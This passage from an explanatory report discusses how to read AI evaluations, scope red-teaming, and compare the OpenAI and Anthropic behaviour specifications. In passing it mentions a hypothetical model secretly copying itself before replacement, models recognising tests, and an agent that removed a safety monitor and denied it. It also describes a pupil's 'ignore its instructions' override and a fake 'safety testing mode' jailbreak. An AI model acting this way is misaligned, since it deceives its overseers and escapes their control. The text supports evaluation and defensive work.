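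In a separate set of 24 scenarios, including the one with the encrypted files, the news came as readings from monitors and sensors. Most models then rarely stuck with the outdated action. The researchers also used these scenarios to test filters that check an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. Three filters that were given only the action caught none of the 24 harmful ones, since "log it and wait" looks harmless by itself. A fourth that was also given the state of the system caught all 24. That information included exactly the facts that made the action harmful, so the score is an upper limit on what such a filter would catch in practice.

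Multiple-choice scenarios have a further weakness when the model will be used as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that such tests assume an agent built on the model would act in a real situation as the model says it would when the situation is described. In their example, a model learns it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself. In a questionnaire, the model reads these facts in a few sentences and answers yes or no. An agent would have to piece them together from an email about a software update, mixed in with messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would list copying itself as an option. They concede that how far the answers carry over is still an open question. The difference that Choi and Kwon found between written updates and sensor readings suggests that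 the format can matter a great deal.

### Does worst-case testing avoid the problem?

A developer might accept all this and reply that the most important tests don't depend on the mix of contexts. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so

p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ ≤ the largest f

whatever the shares are. A tester who finds the largest f can ignore how people will use the model. Dangerous-capability evaluations work roughly like this. Testers switch off the safeguards, give the model good tools and ask it to do something plainly harmful, such as break into a network. If it can't do it even then, nobody's customers can use it for that, whatever they intend.

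For severe harms, this is a good argument, and Wang and colleagues partly accept it. They want regulators to focus on uses, but they allow rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, where the risk is severe and plausible and comes from the technology itself. They still object to California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, because such an assessment leaves out the users and organisations around the model. That objection is strong when the harm depends on how a clinic organises its work, but weaker for a cyberattack, where the user may have to do little more than give the model an instruction.

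Worst-case testing doesn't help much with ordinary mistakes. Any model fails nearly every time in some context, such as an obscure language or an unreadable photograph, so the largest f is close to 1 and is no use to a deployer. A parent choosing a dosing app needs to know how often it gets doses wrong. Even for severe harms, testers find only the largest f among the harms and conditions they try. A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how many conditions this testing involves.

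AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had three OpenAI models attack it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments to test them and built its own tools, all without human help.

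AISI was open about the conditions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of the conditions in the table. The last column compares each condition with what a real attacker might face.

| Condition | In the test | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | Easier than for a member of the public |
| Tools | A machine running Kali Linux, a system that comes with hacking tools | Similar, since anyone can download it |
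| Starting access | A connection to the network but no login, plus a router fault that let the models pose as machines inside it | Easier than AISI intended |
| Defenders | Automated protection, but no person or AI responding to an attack | Easier than at a well-defended company |
| Network | Small, with no cloud services or real users; updates from before September 2026; some Windows protections off | Could be easier or harder |
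| Effort | A median of 73 million tokens (word fragments) for GPT-6.2 Astra, with no human guidance | Harder than with an expert steering |
| Goal | Recover a scrambled copy of one administrator's password | Narrower than most attacks |

These conditions describe a particular attacker, who already has access to the network, can spend a few hundred dollars and doesn't need to avoid detection. Red-teamers make a similar choice when they decide which attacker to imitate. A test based on one attacker is useful, but its results may not hold for others.

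The result shows that the models can carry out a long and difficult attack by themselves in at least one realistic setting. Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the true success rate under these conditions were below about 78 per cent. A company's security team can act on this finding without knowing what OpenAI intends the models for. The result is not an upper limit on what the models can do, because a human expert might have got further with the same model, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help one. It also doesn't predict how a given company would fare, because a team of defenders might have stopped the attack.

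A failure is harder to interpret than a success. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't get through this network with these tools and this much effort, but it might succeed with a larger budget, better software around it or a person to help when it got stuck. On an earlier AISI range, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a team that made only one attempt would have had a 70 per cent chance of concluding that the model couldn't do it. An attacker who made ten attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

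This complicates the worst-case argument, because a safety claim based on inability needs the kind of result that depends most on the test conditions. Testers can make a model's failure more convincing by allowing far more time and money than a plausible attacker would have, adding expert help, and showing that the model had stopped improving well before the limit. If the model's weights will be public, they can also fine-tune it to do the harmful task before testing it. Each step replaces an assumption about intended use with one about the attacker's resources, which is often easier to defend but can go out of date as tools improve and prices fall.

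Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a good result may partly reflect how a model behaves when it believes it is in a test.

### How to read an evaluation report

A reader with a particular use in mind can check an evaluation report for answers to the following questions. If an answer is missing, the developer may have it.

- What did the testers count as a failure, and for whom? A refusal may be a success in a public chat app and a failure in a clinic. If the testers rated advice without a reader in mind, have someone who knows the intended users rate a sample again.
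- How many of the prompts came from the context that matters here? An average over 50,000 prompts says almost nothing about children's doses if three of them were about doses. If the model made no mistakes in n relevant prompts, a failure rate as high as about 3/n is still plausible, so 100 clean answers are compatible with 3 errors in every 100.
- Which version of the model did they test, with which system prompt, tools and filters? Look for differences from the planned product, and rerun at least part of the test with the product's own configuration.
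- Were the safeguards on? With safeguards off, the test measures what the model is able to do. With safeguards on, it measures what this kind of tester could get it to do.
- Did the model take actions or only answer questions about them? For an agent, look for tests in which it had real or simulated tools and had to work out the situation for itself.
- How much effort did the testers allow? Look for the number of attempts, the time, the cost and any human help. If the model was still improving when the budget ran out, a failure means little.
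- Where did the model start, and what opposed it? An attack that begins inside a network with nobody on watch answers a different question from one that begins outside with a security team on duty.
- Did anything go wrong with the test itself? AISI reported its router fault, which made its result easier to interpret. A report on a complicated test that mentions no such problems may just be less candid.
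- Could another team repeat the test? It would need the prompts or a description of how the testers chose them, the settings and the scoring rule. Developers have good reasons to keep some dangerous prompts secret, but they can let an outside evaluator run them.

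## Choose the scope of red-teaming

Red teams originally imitated a particular enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s used it when modelling how the Soviet Union would behave. A chatbot has no single enemy, so whoever commissions an exercise has to decide in the brief which enemy to imitate, which harms to look for and which version of the product to attack.

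Suppose the company behind the homework tutor writes this brief: "Two testers have three days. They will pose as pupils with ordinary school accounts and use the English chat window to try to get instructions for poisoning someone. An answer counts as a failure if a chemistry teacher thinks it would help a poisoner more than the textbook would." Every part of this reasonable brief assumes something about how people will use the tutor.

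| Choice in the brief | What it assumes | What the test misses if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: a pupil | Only pupils use the accounts | An adult who borrows a child's login |
| Skill and access: school chemistry, a normal account | Nobody better informed will try | A chemistry student who knows what to ask |
| Harm: poisoning instructions | The danger is an answer that helps too much | A careless reply to a pupil who mentions self-harm |
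| Product surface: English chat, no tools | The company won't add web search or other languages | Failures that appear only with those features |
| Time and budget: two people, three days | Attackers give up quickly | What thirty bored pupils find in a term |
| Success: one answer beats the textbook | Harm comes from a single answer | Several harmless answers that add up |

If the testers find nothing, the company can say only that two people posing as pupils failed to get poisoning instructions in three days, not that nobody could get them.

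### How much exercises differ

Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six public exercises, including tests of models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and an event at the hacking conference DEF CON. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it or what to publish afterwards. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so the harder ones may have gone untested.

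Some papers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others assumed one who could tamper with the training data or pay for a lot of computing. The papers also differed in the harms they looked for. Feffer and colleagues found that 69 of the 104 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data. A brief that covers disputed harms also has to specify whose judgement decides what counts as harmful.

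Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none reported its full cost. The findings did not lead any developer to withhold a model. Yet in all six, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues therefore want to keep red-teaming, but they warn that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater". They propose a list of questions for planning an exercise, including whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. They also want developers to name the important risks they knowingly left untested.

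### Start from the harm and the setting

Microsoft's red team chooses its scope by starting with the damage a product could do in the world and then asking how somebody might cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach, drawing on more than 80 operations.

Knowing what the system can do and where people will use it helps red-teamers shorten the list of risks to test. A small model with rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need testing for weapons risks. A model needs more scrutiny when it summarises patient records than when it helps somebody write stories.

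A red-teaming brief that covers only attackers leaves out users with no hostile intent, whom testers can also imitate. In one operation, the team held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender, and labelled 50 images per prompt by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it.

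They also argue for testing the whole product. One video-processing application was vulnerable because of an outdated piece of ordinary software next to the model, which testing the model alone would not have found. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticises the field for focusing on technical flaws in models and general chat products despite decades of broader experience in cybersecurity. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the usual goal as covering the entire "harm surface", meaning all the ways a system could do harm, and supports public exercises run by third parties. More testers with more varied backgrounds would probably cover more of this surface, but never all of it for a general-purpose model.

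Tests of the bare model are still worth doing, since some results carry over to many products. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals carried over surprisingly well to the three non-English languages, even though the later stage of training was only in English. The team doesn't assume that this holds for languages with less training data.

### Two system cards compared

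A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days apart in September. Both companies have since released newer models, but the two cards are worth comparing because they cover similar risks. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.

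For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI each consider a weaker attacker and a stronger one. Anthropic's weaker attacker has a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and wants to make a known weapon. Its stronger attacker is a well-resourced team that wants to make a new weapon and would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. OpenAI similarly considers a novice creating a known threat and an expert creating a new one. Neither developer's pair includes a trained scientist who wants to make a known weapon. However, Anthropic's expert red-teamers did examine known weapons, and OpenAI's more detailed scenarios may cover this case.

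OpenAI wrote three such scenarios for its lower threshold, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It has shown them to selected outsiders but otherwise keeps them secret to avoid helping real attackers. That is a good reason, but the secrecy means the public can't check which attackers are missing. OpenAI also prioritizes biology, where the harm could be more severe, and uses the biology results to rate chemical risk as well. This could underestimate the chemical risk of a model that is better at chemistry than at biology.

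Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate its model. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. With so few raters, the result can depend on which experts are chosen.

In cybersecurity tests, Trajectory Labs, an Anthropic contractor, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to exploit publicly documented software flaws. Its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little, but the card presents this as an expectation, not a measured result. Whether those four sessions count as failures depends on whether the red-teaming brief covers only Fable 5.1 or everything an attacker could use.

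OpenAI's stated threat model covers users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, as well as harm that the model starts itself, without a malicious user. Its worst cases include attacks on infrastructure and on the international financial system. This scope is broader than that of Trajectory Labs' tasks, but much harder to test completely.

Anthropic's results for scripted harmful requests in 16 policy areas depended heavily on the product surface. When testers reached the model directly, without a system prompt, 94.67 per cent of its responses were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat app, 99.53 per cent were harmless. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times higher without the prompt, although the weights were identical. Both figures leave out the extra filters that Anthropic uses in production. The requests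 were in seven languages, which did not include Portuguese, the language the clinic in Lisbon needs.

### A trial that specifies its attacker

Most briefs describe the attacker in only a short phrase. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people who fit such a description. Their study is a randomised trial, not a red-teaming exercise, but it shows what researchers can conclude when they define the attacker precisely.

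The imagined attacker was a novice with a well-equipped laboratory and no human help. The researchers recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

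Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

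Four of the 77 people with language models managed this (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this was one of several secondary comparisons, so it deserves less weight.

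People with models also got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped modestly, but most novices still weren't competent virologists after eight weeks.

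The trial can't rule out a moderate effect on finishing all three central tasks, because few people in either group finished them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It provides even less evidence about trained scientists, whom the entry rules excluded. Among the participants, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much the models helped with growing cells, but that compares novices with slightly more experienced novices. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because they needed to see how to handle cells and equipment. A scientist who learned this years ago has different problems, and might need help with planning or with a neighbouring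 field.

Experts may also get more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or which question to ask next. Anthropic's red-teamers similarly observed that knowledgeable users tended to catch Mythos 5.1's errors, while others carried them forward. The company's biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in adjacent fields. But experts have less to gain in areas they already know. Since expertise can either increase or reduce the benefit, nobody can multiply the novice result by some factor to get a figure for scientists.

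Anthropic's exercise with PhD-level biologists addresses the question more directly. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the work of plant disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model narrowed the gap between them. But all the teams used the model, so the exercise didn't measure what they could have done without it. The task was also defensive and involved a crop disease rather than a human one.

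The trial also used older models, from mid-2025. In a June 2026 card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgement is compatible with the trial's results because it concerns a newer model and a stronger attacker. To measure how much a model helps trained scientists, researchers would need to recruit some, give them tasks outside their speciality and withhold the model from half of them.

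### Narrow or open?

A narrow scope lets testers examine a harm in depth, and another team can repeat the exercise on the next model. If the testers fail to cause the harm, that result is informative because everyone knows what they tried. But they will rarely find a problem that the brief's writer hadn't thought of. Narrow tests also become less useful as models improve. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's card, criticizes the assessment for the stronger biological attacker for drifting from formal tests to "largely vibe checks", because models keep reaching top scores on the formal ones.

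An open scope, in which testers look for anything harmful, turns up more unexpected problems. But if testers report no problems in some area, they may not have looked there. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with vague instructions can also spend their time on failures that matter little where the product is actually used.

Several signs suggest that a scope is too narrow:

- The testers found only problems that the brief had predicted.
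- Most of the findings belong to one category, and the testers made them in the first few hours.
- Everyone played an attacker, and nobody played an ordinary user who was upset, mistaken or in a hurry.
- The testers caused real harm in a way that didn't count, for example by using a second model.
- The brief specifies a model, but customers will get a product with tools, stored memory or other languages.
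- The testers were still finding new problems when the time ran out.
- Only complete success counted, so nobody recorded how far the failed attempts got. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the clearest differences were in partial progress.

A team can usually change the scope during the exercise. Some of the developers that Feffer and colleagues studied used early rounds to decide which risks to investigate further. With ten days for the homework tutor, a company could spend the first three letting teachers, pupils' parents and a security specialist try whatever worries them. It could then write two or three narrow briefs based on what they found, and keep the last day for ideas that arose during testing. The testers should also log unsuccessful attempts, so that the next team can see which areas they explored.

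## Write behaviour rules for settings the model cannot check

Red-teamers can show that a model answers a question, but somebody has to decide whether it should. Developers record these decisions in a model specification and train the model to follow it. Writing the specification is hard because the same question can deserve different answers in different products. Unlike a new hospital employee, who can see the wards and name badges, a model has only the text it is sent, which may be false.

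OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version of 29 October 2026, which has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of its rules are still defaults that deployers and users can change. Anthropic published its current style of specification, a constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the constitution replaced rigid rules with reasoning from principles but kept some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

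### Who can overrule whom

Both texts rank the people who give a model instructions. OpenAI calls a deployer a "developer" and Anthropic calls it an "operator". The October 2025 version of the Spec sorts instructions into five levels, and a higher level overrides a lower one (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | No detailed instructions for making weapons |
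| System | Only OpenAI | No erotica, except in contexts such as science or art |
| Developer | The deployer | A tutor gives hints instead of answers |
| User | The deployer or the user, by saying so | No gratuitous insults |
| Guideline | The deployer or the user, even by implication | No swearing |

Users can change the model's defaults explicitly or by implication. Asking for a roast explicitly permits insults, while asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implies that swearing is fine. Web pages, files and tool outputs have no authority of their own, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

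One of OpenAI's examples is close to the homework tutor. A deployer tells the model to guide a ninth-grade pupil through an algebra problem without solving it. The pupil tells the model to ignore its instructions and give the full solution. The model should keep giving hints, because the deployer's instructions outrank the pupil's. If the deployer told the model to hand out the complete text of copyrighted books, the model should refuse, because a root rule outranks the deployer's instructions.

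Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the 2026 revision with the old text and found the order of authority essentially the same. One exception is the rule about controlling side effects, such as deleted files, which moved from the root level to the user level.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly gives the most trust to Anthropic, then deployers, then users, but this order is not strict. Claude should treat a deployer roughly like a fairly trusted employer, and follow an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the deployer gets. Claude should treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public, unless something suggests otherwise. A deployer can raise or lower that trust, for example by telling Claude to believe users who state their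 occupation, but can't stop Claude from pointing users to emergency services when a life is at risk.

### What the rules take for granted

This much freedom for deployers is reasonable only if most of them are honest and have agreed to some terms. Anthropic requires deployers to accept its usage policy, and holds that by doing so they take on responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms. OpenAI leaves spam, scams and some other misuse mainly to its usage policies and system-level measures, because such misuse depends on what people do with a text after the model has written it. OpenAI also relies on competition, reasoning that deployers who restrict their users too much will lose them. That may be true of a writing app, but a nurse usually can't switch away from the hospital's software, and a lonely teenager may not notice what an app leaves out.

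The rules also depend on the system prompt describing the product truthfully. The software around the model labels each message as the deployer's or the user's, so the model can generally rely on the label, but the message itself may still be false. OpenAI also lets deployers send messages that the model never wrote but that are labelled as its own. A deployer could use these to invent an earlier conversation in which the model confirmed that the user was a doctor. The October 2025 Spec gives the model's past messages no authority, so the invented conversation shouldn't override a rule, but it can still mislead the model about the facts.

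Many of the rules also assume that a person will read the answer. Advice to call a helpline does nothing if a program extracts one number from the reply and discards the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that when others build products on its models, the model cannot know whether there is an end user apart from the deployer, or how its output relates to what that user sees. OpenAI still wants the model to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being".

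In some cases OpenAI avoids the problem by choosing the assumption that does the least damage if it's wrong. When somebody on a video call holds up a chainsaw and asks how to use it, the model should assume they're a beginner. An unnecessary warning wastes a few seconds of an expert's time, but without one a beginner could lose a hand. Similarly, the model should act as if its actions have real side effects, even when the situation looks like a test, unless told otherwise.

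Neither specification necessarily applies to every model its developer makes. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models and says that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution". It promises to keep evaluating how those models can meet the document's core objectives. Meanwhile, a buyer of a specialised model doesn't know, for example, which defaults Anthropic removed or whether the order of authority is the same. OpenAI writes its Spec for the models behind its products and expects the ones it deploys publicly to comply. It also mentions "rail free" models, which can produce restricted content and are useful for safety testing. Customers who fine-tune a model can also override some of its trained behaviour. Anyone preparing a safety case should therefore ask the developer in writing whether a specification covers the exact model in use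 before citing it.

### One question in three products

Suppose someone asks a model, "What is the lethal dose of paracetamol?" Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a common painkiller that can destroy the liver in an overdose. A parent may ask because a toddler got into the medicine cabinet, a novelist because a character dies of an overdose, and someone else because they want to die. Neither specification gives an answer for this exact question, so the model has to apply the general rules.

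With no system prompt, the model knows only the question. Under the October 2025 Spec, it should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and it should never decide whether to refuse by asking what the user intends. The answer depends on OpenAI's rule for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses, which is to give neutral facts but no detailed steps or calculations that could increase the risk of harm. The model could therefore explain that people should stay under the limit on the packet, that an overdose can be fatal even if the person feels well at first, and that anyone who may have taken too much should contact a poison centre or emergency services immediately. It shouldn't calculate a fatal dose for a given body weight.

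The system prompt now describes a reference tool for emergency doctors and nurses, and instructs the model to give precise clinical figures. A doctor treating an overdose has to compare what the patient swallowed with the amount that causes harm, so a general warning is useless. But in the October 2025 Spec, the rule against hazardous information is a root rule, which no deployer can override. The only exceptions OpenAI allows for context are some requests to transform text that the user supplies. The hospital can therefore get its figures only if they don't count as hazardous information. That reading is sensible, because the rule concerns details that could increase the risk of harm, and these figures reduce it. Under this reading, though, the system prompt affects even a root rule, by changing what the rule applies to.

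Anthropic reaches the same result more directly by allowing Claude to give more latitude to someone who asks about maximum medication doses when it has good evidence that the person is a doctor. Claude should still keep in mind that people sometimes pose as doctors to get past its safety training.

**A companion app for teenagers.** The system prompt describes a warm, funny friend for people aged 13 to 17, and the user said yesterday that nobody would miss her. The rule on self-harm now determines the answer. OpenAI applies this rule even when nobody mentions suicide, if the context strongly suggests a credible risk. In its example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the person's distress and not name a shop. With the teenager, it should leave out the figures, tell her that she isn't alone, and encourage her to contact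 a crisis line or an adult she trusts. If she may already have taken tablets, it should tell her to get emergency help at once.

The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec makes earlier conversations more important, because it adds a subsection on how they and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI also added principles for teenagers in December 2025 and has built safeguards for them that call for extra care over self-harm and dangerous substances. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further update in August on appropriate relationships between models and teenagers. In ChatGPT, some of these protections start when users give their age at sign-up. A company that builds its own companion app handles its own sign-up, so the model may learn users' ages only if the company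 or a user mentions them.

#### If the system prompt lies

Someone who wants the exact figure could pay for access to the model and paste in the hospital's system prompt. The model would receive the same text as in the real hospital and could give the same answer while fully following its specification. OpenAI regards this kind of deception as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may act against the user's account. This assigns blame fairly, but action against the account would come too late to protect someone planning to take an overdose that evening.

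The companion app's prompt can be false by accident. Its maker might reuse a prompt from an adult product and forget to mention that the users are now teenagers. The model would then assume the user is an adult unless something in the conversation, such as a remark about homework, gave away her age. Anthropic wants Claude to adjust when there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but not to guess someone's age from weak evidence, so a teenager who writes like an adult would get the answer meant for adults.

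A false prompt can also make the model too careful. If someone told the hospital's model that its users were children, a doctor who needed a figure would get a helpline number instead. Claude should check requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests for more caution. This makes sense when a wrong answer can kill and withholding one is only annoying, but in an emergency department, withholding an answer can also do serious harm.

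### Choose one answer for a thousand people

Since Claude usually can't check who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting, and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would do harm, while others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

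OpenAI sometimes reasons similarly. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI prefers a playful answer that wouldn't spoil a child's belief, because the user might be a parent with a child listening. An adult loses little from such an answer.

The medicine question shows how this works with numbers. Suppose 1,000 people send it in each setting, and the model can give one of three answers: the exact clinical figure, general safety advice, or support without any figures. Count the value of the exact figure to an ordinary sender as 1 point. General advice is worth 0.8 points to the public but only 0.2 to a clinician, and support is worth 0.3 points to the public and nothing to a clinician. For each sender who would use the answer to hurt themselves or somebody else, suppose the exact figure adds 300 points of harm on average, general advice adds 20, and support adds none. With b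 and h again standing for benefit and harm per sender, and m for the number of dangerous senders, the value of an answer is

value = (1,000 − m) × b − m × h

All of these numbers are invented.

| Setting | Dangerous senders (m) | Exact figure | General advice | Support, no figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 5 | −505 | **696** | 299 |
| Hospital tool | 1 | **699** | 180 | 0 |
| Teenage companion | 40 | −11,040 | −32 | **288** |

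The best answer is different in each setting, even though the question and the harm an answer does to a given kind of sender stay the same. This is partly because clinicians value the answers differently, but much of the difference comes from the number of dangerous senders. The model can't count these senders, so it has to estimate their number from what the system prompt suggests about the product. The calculation therefore includes an assumption about use.

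How accurately a developer must estimate the number of dangerous senders depends on the setting. With no system prompt, general advice is the best answer for anywhere from 1 to 24 dangerous senders, so a rough guess is good enough. In the hospital, giving the exact figure is best if there are two dangerous senders, but general advice is better if there are three. A developer would need a remarkably good survey to know which answer is right. The developer could do more by having the hospital check staff logins, which keeps out most of the dangerous senders, than by asking the model to think harder about who might be writing.

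How the model answers a prompt can also change who sends it. If people learn that a hospital prompt gets them the exact figure, those who want it for harm will start using hospital prompts, and a policy that was best at first may become a bad one. OpenAI makes this argument about political persuasion. It says the model should not write persuasion tailored to a voter's personal characteristics, even for a user who describes himself and asks the model to change his mind, because anyone could then pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

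Some of OpenAI's rules don't follow from this arithmetic. The model may give the volume of "a spherical bomb" with a radius of one metre, but must refuse if the user asks for help building it and wants the volume to work out how much explosive to buy. The second user could find the formula in a school textbook, so refusing prevents almost no harm. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has stated an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it. People can reasonably disagree about whether a model's answer endorses anything, but the rule is better grounded because it relies on what the user wrote rather than on a guess about 999 others.

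### Fixed prohibitions and judgement

A fixed prohibition doesn't require the model to guess what setting it is in. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system-level message puts the model in a "safety testing mode" and tells it to obey every request. A user then asks for a sexual story about a school pupil. The model should refuse whether or not the testing mode is real, so it doesn't have to work that out. A prohibition like this should hold for a tutor, a hospital tool or a product nobody has thought of yet, as long as the model still follows its training there.

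A fixed rule also blocks people who have good reasons to ask. OpenAI forbids its models to give a precise recipe for methamphetamine with quantities, temperatures and durations, even in answer to informational or historical questions, so a forensic chemist gets the same refusal as a drug maker. That is tolerable when few honest people need the information or when they can get it elsewhere. A fixed ban on information about dangerous doses would be much worse, since hospitals, parents and poison centres need it every day.

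Even fixed prohibitions require the model to use judgement. OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors allows non-graphic sex education and accounts of abuse, so the model has to distinguish these from prohibited content. Its rule on weapons concerns "detailed, actionable steps", and a chemist and a novelist may disagree about what counts as detailed. Anthropic reserves its hard constraints for flagrant cases, where Claude would knowingly do something prohibited or thinks it quite likely that it would. It leaves uncertain cases to judgement, so attackers will naturally try to make their requests look uncertain.

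A rule can also contain an assumption about which mistake is safe. Under the October 2025 Spec, a model should do nothing when two root rules conflict. Doing nothing is usually safe when an agent is about to delete files, but it isn't safe when a parent asks for help because their child has swallowed tablets. The model can often avoid the conflict by referring the parent to a poison centre, but this works only because someone with more information is on duty there to answer the phone.

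Mowshowitz sees OpenAI and Anthropic moving further apart, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on Claude's character. In a setting the developer didn't foresee, good judgement will probably do better than a list of rules if the model has the facts. If a deployer lies to the model, even excellent judgement can lead to the wrong answer, and a crude prohibition may do better. So developers should use fixed prohibitions where even a true account of the context would rarely justify answering. Where a true account would often justify answering, as with the hospital, developers can leave the decision to the model's judgement, but somebody outside the model should check that the account is true.

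### Test whether the model follows its rules

A specification describes what a developer wants, which can differ from what the model does. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and it said the same about the 2026 version. Constantin notes that a week before that version came out, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to be open about the differences, for example in system cards. A deployer can't tell from these statements how often its own product will break a rule.

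Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses much more often without the chat app's system prompt, although a rule meant to hold in every setting should hold without the prompt too. The models in *IatroBench* that withheld medical steps from laypeople are harder to judge. Under both specifications, models should adjust their answers to the reader, but a patient who needs to come off a drug safely may be worse off without the missing steps. To decide whether a model followed the rules, someone has to judge the answer itself as well as how it differs between readers.

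Choi and Kwon found that models also respond to claims about what is verified, even when they cannot check those claims. A system prompt that describes its users as "verified clinicians" may therefore affect the answers whether or not anyone verified the users.

A deployer can test this. The company behind the hospital tool could write 20 versions of the overdose question and send each one ten times with the tool's real system prompt, ten times with the companion app's prompt and ten times with no prompt. That gives 600 answers for clinicians and a specialist in teenage mental health to mark. The company should then repeat the test with false prompts, such as a hospital prompt followed by messages that clearly come from a frightened fifteen-year-old, to see whether the conflict changes the model's answers. The examples in a specification are a poor source of test questions. Mowshowitz complains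 that many of the new ones in OpenAI's Spec have answers that already follow from several rules, so they don't show what the model should do in a hard case.

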